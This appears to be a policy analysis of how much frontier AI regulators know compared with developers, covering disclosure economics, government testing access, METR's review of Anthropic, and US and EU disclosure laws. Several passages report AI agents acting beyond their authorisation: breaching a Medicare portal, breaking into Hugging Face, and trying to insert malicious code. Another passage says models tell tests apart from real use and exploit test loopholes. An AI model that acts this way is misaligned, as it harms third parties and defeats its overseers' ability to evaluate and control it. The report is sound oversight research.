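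| Rewards and recognition | Feedlots install air monitors in exchange for an amnesty on violations | Low | High |
| Voluntary requests | Water companies answer a survey | High | Low |
| Formal meetings | Firms testify at hearings or join advisory committees | Medium | Low |
| Informal contact | An official phones a trade association about motorcycle brakes | High | High |

A legal duty gives firms a strong reason to disclose information, but the regulator has to know what to ask for, and firms seldom volunteer more. It is also hard to prove that an answer is incomplete. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances or face fines of up to $25,000 a day. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty, companies handed over 11,000 old studies that they should already have submitted, though some blamed unclear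 rules.

The low rating for approval decisions is more surprising, since a drug company cannot sell a new drug without submitting its data. But favourable data help win approval, so the applicant has a reason to leave out the rest. Eli Lilly failed to tell the FDA about deaths overseas when it applied to sell the drug Oraflex. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it. Penalties and the prospect of needing the agency's approval again reduce this temptation. The rating concerns only how well an agency obtains unfavourable facts, and a demanding reviewer can still make an applicant do better research, as in Tai's model.

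Because any single source may mislead, Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to compare several. A firm that knows others will check its story has more reason to be honest. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding sources can leave the listener worse off when disclosing checkable facts is costly, because each source may reveal less if the others reveal more.

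### Whether confidentiality helps

Informal contact has the highest rating for both strategies, partly because other firms cannot see it. If competitors never learn who talked, they cannot retaliate, and the offer of 12 works again. An official can also quietly reward a helpful firm with news of the agency's plans, or ignore calls from an unhelpful one. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that laws requiring agencies to meet in public and release their records have a drawback that lawyers had overlooked, and that some confidentiality helps regulators learn.

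This conclusion runs against decades of American administrative law, which has promoted openness largely to prevent regulatory capture. Coglianese and colleagues admit that private favours in return for information may look just like corruption. They answer that firms will supply self-serving information under any procedure, so secrecy mostly adds information that is unfavourable to the firms. This seems too optimistic, because no critic is present in a private conversation to challenge the self-serving information.

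Coglianese and colleagues cite a study by William West of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before adopting them. New empirical information from public comments had a substantial influence on only one, while informal political processes changed fourteen. Public comments seem to be a poor source of facts. But "political processes" could mean pressure as easily as information, so the study is at best suggestive evidence that officials learned more in private.

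Coglianese and colleagues also suggest that agencies could release records of their private contacts after three to five years, and that auditors could look for abuses in the meantime. Any fact critical to a new rule would still have to appear in the agency's public justification, so officials would need to confirm a private tip by more open means. Frontier AI might need stronger safeguards, because it has so few developers that competitors could often guess who had talked.

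### Information rent

In the example, the regulator gives the firm favourable treatment in exchange for information. In "Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs" (1982), the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed this problem for a regulator that sets a monopolist's price and subsidy without knowing its costs. The firm has a reason to exaggerate its costs, so the regulator has to make honesty worthwhile. The extra profit that a firm earns from its private information is called an information rent.

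Suppose a safety measure is worth 100 to the public. It costs some firms 20 and others 60, the two types are equally common, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Half the measure costs half as much but provides a benefit of 70. The regulator pays for the work, and a firm accepts any offer that at least covers its costs.

| Offer | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm | Average benefit minus payment |
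|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for the full measure | Full measure, profit 40 | Full measure, profit 0 | 40 |
| 20 for the full measure | Full measure, profit 0 | Nothing | 40 |
| 40 for the full measure or 30 for half | Full measure, profit 20 | Half measure, profit 0 | 50 |

The first offer gets the full measure from every firm but pays low-cost firms a large rent, while the second pays no rent but gets nothing from high-cost firms. The third gives the regulator the best result by accepting less from high-cost firms. The regulator has to offer 40 for the full measure because a low-cost firm could otherwise take 30 for the half measure and keep 20 of it. If the regulator paid high-cost firms 60 to do the full measure, low-cost firms would demand more than 40.

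A regulator that knew each firm's costs would pay exactly those costs and achieve an average of 60. The public therefore loses 10 per firm because the regulator lacks this information, even with the best of these offers. A less informed regulator has to pay firms to report truthfully, accept a cruder rule or, as here, do some of both. An AI authority is unlikely to pay developers in cash, but it could offer a longer deadline or a lighter reporting duty, also a form of rent.

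### When an AI rule is enforceable

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that can only observe how an AI system performs on a limited number of tests. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its revenue according to the test results. The regulator wants to design licences so that a provider can expect to earn more than the fee if, and only if, it meets the regulator's rule. This puts the burden of proof on the provider.

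Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, this is possible exactly when any random mix of non-compliant behaviours is also non-compliant. Some rules don't have this property. Suppose a rule requires a model to be right more than 70% of the time for each of two groups of users. One model is right 95% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second, and another does the reverse. Both models break the rule, but a provider that picks between them with equal probability for each request gives right answers 77.5% of the time to both groups, and so complies without improving either model.

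The regulator cannot solve this by adjusting the licence. The provider's expected revenue from the mix is the average of what the two models would earn separately. If that average covers the fee, at least one of the failing models would earn enough to cover it too. The regulator must therefore either let in a provider that breaks the rule or keep out one that meets it.

A checklist usually has this problem, because a provider can fail it in several different ways and then mix them. The regulator can adopt a stricter rule that treats every mix of failing behaviours as a failure, but this also excludes some compliant providers. It could also set a minimum for a cruder measure, such as a weighted average of the two groups' accuracy. This minimum is enforceable because mixing two models that fall below it can never produce one that meets it.

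In a simulation, a provider drew its outputs at random from three forbidden patterns. A regulator that compared the outputs with each pattern separately gave the provider a profitable licence, whereas one that also forbade all mixtures of the patterns did not. The theorem helps check whether a proposed rule can work in principle. But it assumes that providers know how their models behave and stay out of the market if they expect to lose money. If neither the developer nor the regulator knows about a danger, the developer cannot work out whether to expect a loss.

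### Deliberate ignorance

A firm can also avoid disclosing a fact by never learning it. In the earlier example of eight firms, half had tested their products. With no duty to disclose, a firm that runs a test can publish a result of 3 or 4 and withhold a result of 1 or 2, in which case the regulator rates it at the silent firms' average of 2.17. Testing therefore gives the firm an average rating of about 2.83, which is about 0.67 higher than the 2.17 it would get without a test.

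If the law makes firms publish every test result, a firm that tests can expect an average rating of 2.5. A firm that doesn't test also gets 2.5, because its silence can now mean only that it doesn't know the result. Testing therefore gains the firm nothing, so no firm will run a test that costs anything, and the regulator's right to see the results will yield no information.

The effect is weaker in Polinsky and Shavell's model because a firm that knows how risky its product is can set a more profitable price. Some firms therefore test even when they must disclose, but fewer than under a voluntary system. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can be better for society. A duty to disclose reveals bad results and stops buyers from unfairly suspecting untested firms. The extra testing under a voluntary system reveals more good results, so more people buy products that are safer than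 they had thought. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which of these effects is larger.

Their model leaves out two things that matter for frontier AI, and these have opposite implications for mandatory disclosure. First, harm in the model falls only on buyers, who can protect themselves by not buying. A safety regulator worries more about harm to outsiders and mainly needs the bad results, which a voluntary system leaves hidden. Second, firms in the model cannot use what they learn to make their products safer. If developers fix many of the problems they find, discouraging them from testing does more damage than the model implies.

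Liability can also change firms' incentives. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then have no reason to care about the risk, so the firm loses no sales by disclosing it, and voluntary and mandatory disclosure work equally well. The firm also has a reason to test, because it needs to know how much it will have to pay. These effects depend on the firm being able to pay, which is doubtful for a very large accident. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure is as difficult as before.

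If firms had to test as well as disclose, they could not gain by avoiding the required tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that it can, because regulators know too little about what firms should look for. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

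An AI developer under a similar duty to test could run the required tests and avoid looking for anything else, so the duty would remove the advantage of ignorance only for dangers the regulator has already thought of. The regulator would also need a way to discover tests that the developer ran and kept secret, such as the power to demand documents or question staff under oath.

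## What regulators of frontier AI know compared with developers

Three public bodies have the most direct need to understand frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them with the developers' agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance with the EU's AI Act. What such bodies know depends on their resources, which models developers let them examine, and how soon they hear about accidents.

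### Staff, money and computing power

AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the institute at the time. The report covers the year to March 31, 2026. AISI also had access agreements with the major developers. In July a minister said that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

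In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That month's Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit (Professional Security, *Budget comments*). The unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escape control.

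Developers spend far more. Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. The extra money for AISI is about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or 1.3% of $12 billion.

This comparison is crude. The £120 million comes on top of an existing budget and may have to last several years. Anthropic's expenses include the cost of serving customers, and most of its research goes into building models, which a public tester doesn't need to do. The figures show that AISI could not repeat a developer's research, but it may still have enough money to check the parts that matter for safety.

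Funding also doesn't automatically give governments technical capacity. DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than its capital budget in 2025–26 because of a supercomputer project. And governments need developers' products for some of their work. A new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats is due to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is not a regulator, but a government that relies on two companies for that much help may find it harder to be strict with them.

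Public bodies can also get expertise from outside organizations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and works with AISI. This may well be cheaper than building the same team twice. But an authority still needs some staff of its own who can tell good advice from bad, and METR depends on developers for access to their models.

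None of the British figures describes CAISI or the AI Office, so they can't settle whether those two bodies have the staff they need.

### Who could test which models

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a parliamentary answer by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, states that AISI, the UK's testing institute, examines models before and after release only when developers volunteer them. When later asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. The developers therefore knew more about AISI's access than Parliament did.

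Voluntary access can be extensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, including versions unavailable to the public, and to internal security information. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

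But access can also differ greatly between authorities. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected technology partners and security companies. By May, AISI was the only public authority in Europe that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but still had no hands-on access. OpenAI, by contrast, had approached the Commission and offered it a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

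Anthropic may not have refused the Commission access to Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. He also could not yet say which EU body would receive OpenAI's model, and gave no details of how that body would keep it secure. The Commission may therefore have lacked preparation as well as access.

AISI's own access proved less secure than it had looked when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first submitting it to the institute, although similar American organisations had received access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI was still working closely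 with Anthropic and had carried out pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials worried that it was part of a protectionist shift among American technology companies. Such a shift would fit with the export restrictions the US government had briefly placed on two earlier Anthropic models in June. One difficulty with this explanation, Ticong points out, is that AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though that model had also been limited to selected American organisations after a US government review.

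AISI could have examined Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Mythos 5.1 allows, and a security institute would most want to test that work. Testing Mythos 5.1 later could still uncover problems, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

### What authorities learned late

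In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The model was still in training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

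The dates alone don't show how long OpenAI withheld anything. If its staff noticed the breach in June, the company didn't tell the Australian government for months. If they noticed it much later, neither side knew for most of that time, and a rule requiring prompt reports would have made little difference until OpenAI discovered the breach.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 4, the chair of the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether those requirements were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), based its description of the break-in on what had been "widely reported".

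The European Commission was in a somewhat better position, because companies have to report serious incidents to its AI Office. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies had filed reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

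Virkkunen also attributed the incomplete picture to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents are doing. This makes it hard to say how much of the problem comes from companies not reporting what they know. Even if a company reports every incident it knows of, the Commission may still learn of others from a newspaper.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a developer in 2026 came from METR rather than a government. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than governments expect.

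METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and records of how much code employees produced, and they interviewed about fifteen members of staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive, and the interviews avoided certain topics, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

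METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks whose results a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

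When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this either, because its view of them had changed several times as more data arrived.

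#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic's reason, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

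Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

Competitors can read whatever the public can, which is a serious argument against publication but a much weaker one against telling a regulator in confidence. Coglianese and colleagues' case for some secrecy between firms and officials applies unusually well here, because publishing the facts could itself do harm.

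The redactions also illustrate a trade-off in voluntary access, because reviewers who learn more sensitive information give the company more to remove. In October three METR researchers reviewed another part of Anthropic's work on risk using only the company's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The later team saw much more but could publish much less of what it saw.

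#### The public report and the private one

METR could also compare two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It also said that its Claude models wrote a large majority of the code in its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

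In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

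The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was safely below two, when its own staff thought it was close and might already be above. Readers of the August report did not know that Anthropic had left out a less reassuring passage, so they had little reason for the extreme scepticism that Milgrom's unravelling argument requires.

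Despite the understatement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster research. An official relying on the public report could therefore have judged the danger in July correctly but misjudged how soon it might grow.

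### Four kinds of gap

These cases involve four different problems, which call for different remedies.

| Who lacks what | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator lacks facts that the developer holds | Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration | A duty to disclose, or a right of access |
| Both lack the facts | Agents whose developer doesn't know what they are doing | Better monitoring, tests and research |
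| The developer lacks facts that the state holds | Classified intelligence about people trying to steal or misuse a model | Confidential briefings for the developer |
| The regulator has the facts but lacks the skill to use them | Published figures on how much code a developer's staff produce | Expert staff or outside advisers |

In 2026, AI developers were sometimes as unaware as regulators of flaws in the developers' own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company then raised its assessment of that risk for the earlier period. If a regulator had asked Anthropic about its safeguards during those months, the company could have given an honest but wrong answer.

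Better tests may not be enough to solve this. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that help with AI research have also become harder to measure as they have improved. By August, Anthropic's models scored so well on its best task-based tests in this area that the tests could no longer separate a good model from a better one.

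Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts before the evidence is in, it may lock in a rule that doesn't work, but if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Getting facts from developers eases this dilemma only to the extent that developers have them.

Developers' own staff can also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by a factor of only about two. Both figures could be correct if most of the extra work did little to improve the models, or if researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish. But METR found such reports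 hard to interpret, and McCandlish admitted that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

The state sometimes knows more than the developer. A developer can see what its customers ask a model to do, but an intelligence agency may know who those customers really are, which other tools they use and whom they plan to attack. There is little public evidence about how large this gap is. Governments also learn about models by testing them, and Narayan (2026) told Parliament in March that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. A disclosure duty on developers does not require the government to share what it knows with them.

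The shortage of skill is easiest to see when the figures are public. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) worked out what this might mean for researchers' total output. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time coding and half on other work, and AI multiplies the code by eight but doesn't help with anything else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

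If coding had taken only 30% of the time, the same formula would give 8^0.3, or about 1.9. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI, which is doubtful. Still, every model METR tried implied that researchers' output had more than doubled. An official without this training might have accepted the eightfold figure without question or dismissed it as a boast.

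Regulators also need skill to judge a company's arguments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought that the small sample, the framing and the wording of the questions made the results weak evidence about overall risk. A regulator receiving the same report under a disclosure duty would have needed someone who understood survey design to notice these problems.

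### Why internal deployment is the hardest case

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, academics test it, journalists investigate it and competitors look for its weaknesses. A regulator can learn from all of them without the company's help. Kwon and Casper point out that none of this information exists for a model used only inside the company. They describe the problem as circular, because a regulator would need to know about a system to ask for information about it, and can find out about it only by asking.

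Three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026, were behind much of Anthropic's acceleration. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have argued that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The internal models' scores made the acceleration visible. Even an excellent government laboratory that tested every model on the day of its release would have missed it.

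Before METR's visit, outsiders had to interpret Anthropic's occasional remarks. In April the AI safety group Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by its apparent claim of a fourfold rise in productivity, or how carefully it had surveyed its staff. Redwood thought the claim was nearly the only direct public evidence on the question.

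Internal systems are also harder to define. According to Kwon and Casper, one internal system may call on others and modify the code they depend on. An inspector who checked only one model's answers would miss risks that arise from how these systems interact. Two teams in the same company may also give the same model different instructions and so, in effect, use different systems.

Oversight that starts at release is also too late to prevent some incidents. The Medicare breach happened during training, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Companies use their internal models to build the models they release later, so what they do with the internal models affects the released ones.

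Other industries show that earlier oversight is possible. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug development, where companies submit plans for trials before starting them. But a nuclear plant's layout changes slowly and its inspectors know which instruments to watch, whereas it is less clear what an inspector inside an AI company should examine. The inspector would also know secrets that competitors and foreign governments want.

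Some evidence suggests that developers will accept close inspection. For a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions were generally unimportant to the conclusions. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Such access depends on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw or narrow, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

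### How far the claim of under-investment holds

A small amount of research turned out to be very informative, which is the best reason to think that governments had done too little. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, about half a year of one person's time, and the results surprised well-informed observers. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

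If half a year of one person's work can change experts' view of how fast AI is advancing, then much less of this research is probably being done than would be best for society. The half-year excludes the time Anthropic's staff spent helping and the years METR spent building its expertise, but the total would still be tiny compared with what is at stake. However, a government with no power or wish to act on the pace of AI research would gain little from the information.

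The UK is the strongest counterexample. AISI has a large technical team and has given developers information that mattered to them. During the summer it recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cybersecurity tests.

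AISI's experience also suggests that governments can lack access to models even when they have enough money. The institute had the staff, the budget and a record of useful work, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release. An additional £120 million does not oblige a developer to share a model. Mondaq says the episode exposed the limits of voluntary testing and notes that a parliamentary committee wanted to give the institute a basis in law.

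The EU's difficulties are less clear evidence of under-investment. The Commission received answers to its questions and was still analysing some of them in November. Its information may be incomplete because it has too few staff, because companies reported too little, or because nobody was watching the agents closely enough. Each explanation would justify a different response, and Virkkunen's remarks support the last two more directly than the first.

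Developers know far more than governments about what their models can do and how fast the models are improving, as one would expect, since developers profit from that knowledge. Their record on harm to outsiders was much weaker in 2026. They sometimes lost track of their own agents, and Anthropic overlooked a gap in its safeguards for most of a year. This fits Arrow's argument that private firms will do too little research when much of the benefit goes to others.

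Governments as a group therefore probably under-invest in information about frontier AI, though the British government does so less, and developers probably under-invest in some of the same information. Hiring more engineers would help officials understand what they already receive and test the models they can access, but to see Anthropic's internal data they would have needed the company's consent or a legal right.

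## Disclosure duties for frontier AI developers

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it. A disclosure duty gives officials some information whether or not the developer agrees. California and the European Union already have such duties for frontier AI, and New York's will start on January 1, 2027. The value of these laws depends on what developers do before they file a report and what officials can do afterwards, because a report alone doesn't make anyone safer.

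### How disclosure is meant to reduce risk

Suppose a new model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Disclosure should reduce the risk in five steps:

1. The developer finds out that the model has this ability.
2. The developer reports it truthfully.
3. Someone who receives the report understands how serious it is.
4. That person, or someone they alert, has the means to act.
5. The developer foresees all this and fixes the problem before anyone makes it do so.

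Much of the benefit of disclosure duties may come from developers changing their behavior because they know they will have to report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect that a duty to report the results of safety tests could deter developers from compromising safety to speed up development. But a developer has little reason to change in advance if it thinks officials won't understand its report or can't act on it.

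A weakness at any one step limits what the others can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding, reporting, understanding and acting each work 80% of the time. All four then work in about 41% of cases. If officials had the means to act only 20% of the time, all four would work in about 10% of cases, and perfectly truthful reports would raise that to only about 13%.

Disclosure can also help lawmakers who are not yet ready to set safety rules, because a report that officials cannot act on now might still lead a legislature to pass a better law later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

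### What the three laws require

The text of California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Governor Hochul signed the original version of New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she objected in a memorandum at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to clarify it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the original article with one closely modelled on California's law.

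| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| Published documents | Safety framework and a report on each released model | Same as California | Summary of the training content |
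| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Regular reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as California | No fixed schedule, but the Code of Practice asks for a description of use |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

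The two American laws put most of their duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each release, covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. But the main penalty provisions in both states apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would be breaking the law without facing fines under those provisions.

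The EU's duties apply to much smaller models. The AI Office suggests treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. That is a thousandth of the American threshold. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of all these models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

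The American laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both could be prime targets of an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Both laws also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if the state has designated that rule.

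### Whether the developer has to look

California and New York require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, but neither state tells them which tests to run. The subjects include how a developer decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risks from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework requirements identical, although New York's text requires a description "in detail".

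The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for not following them. A company that promised to test whether every model could help with viruses would therefore have to run those tests, while one that promised only to consider suitable tests could comply by doing very little.

A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. It could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. A court might hold the developer to the published version until then, but neither law settles this.

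Both states define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The definition excludes dangers that neither developers nor regulators could have foreseen, so the laws do little to address them.

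The EU handles this step better because its law requires developers to evaluate their models. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told ECO and three other news outlets that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test the models and must keep monitoring them once they are on the market. Developers therefore have less room to stay deliberately ignorant than they would under a rule that covers only the tests they choose to run, though someone still has to think of the right test.

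### Whether the report is truthful and complete

Both American laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This should deter outright lies more than careful wording. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would probably have been safe, since it was consistent with the company's private central estimate. A statement about the speed of research also may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

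Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law expressly entitles the state office to see that text, which seems a strange omission, because officials can't judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what was removed.

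SB 53 also protects some employees who can help California learn what a developer leaves out. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The company then loses unless it proves, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for other reasons.

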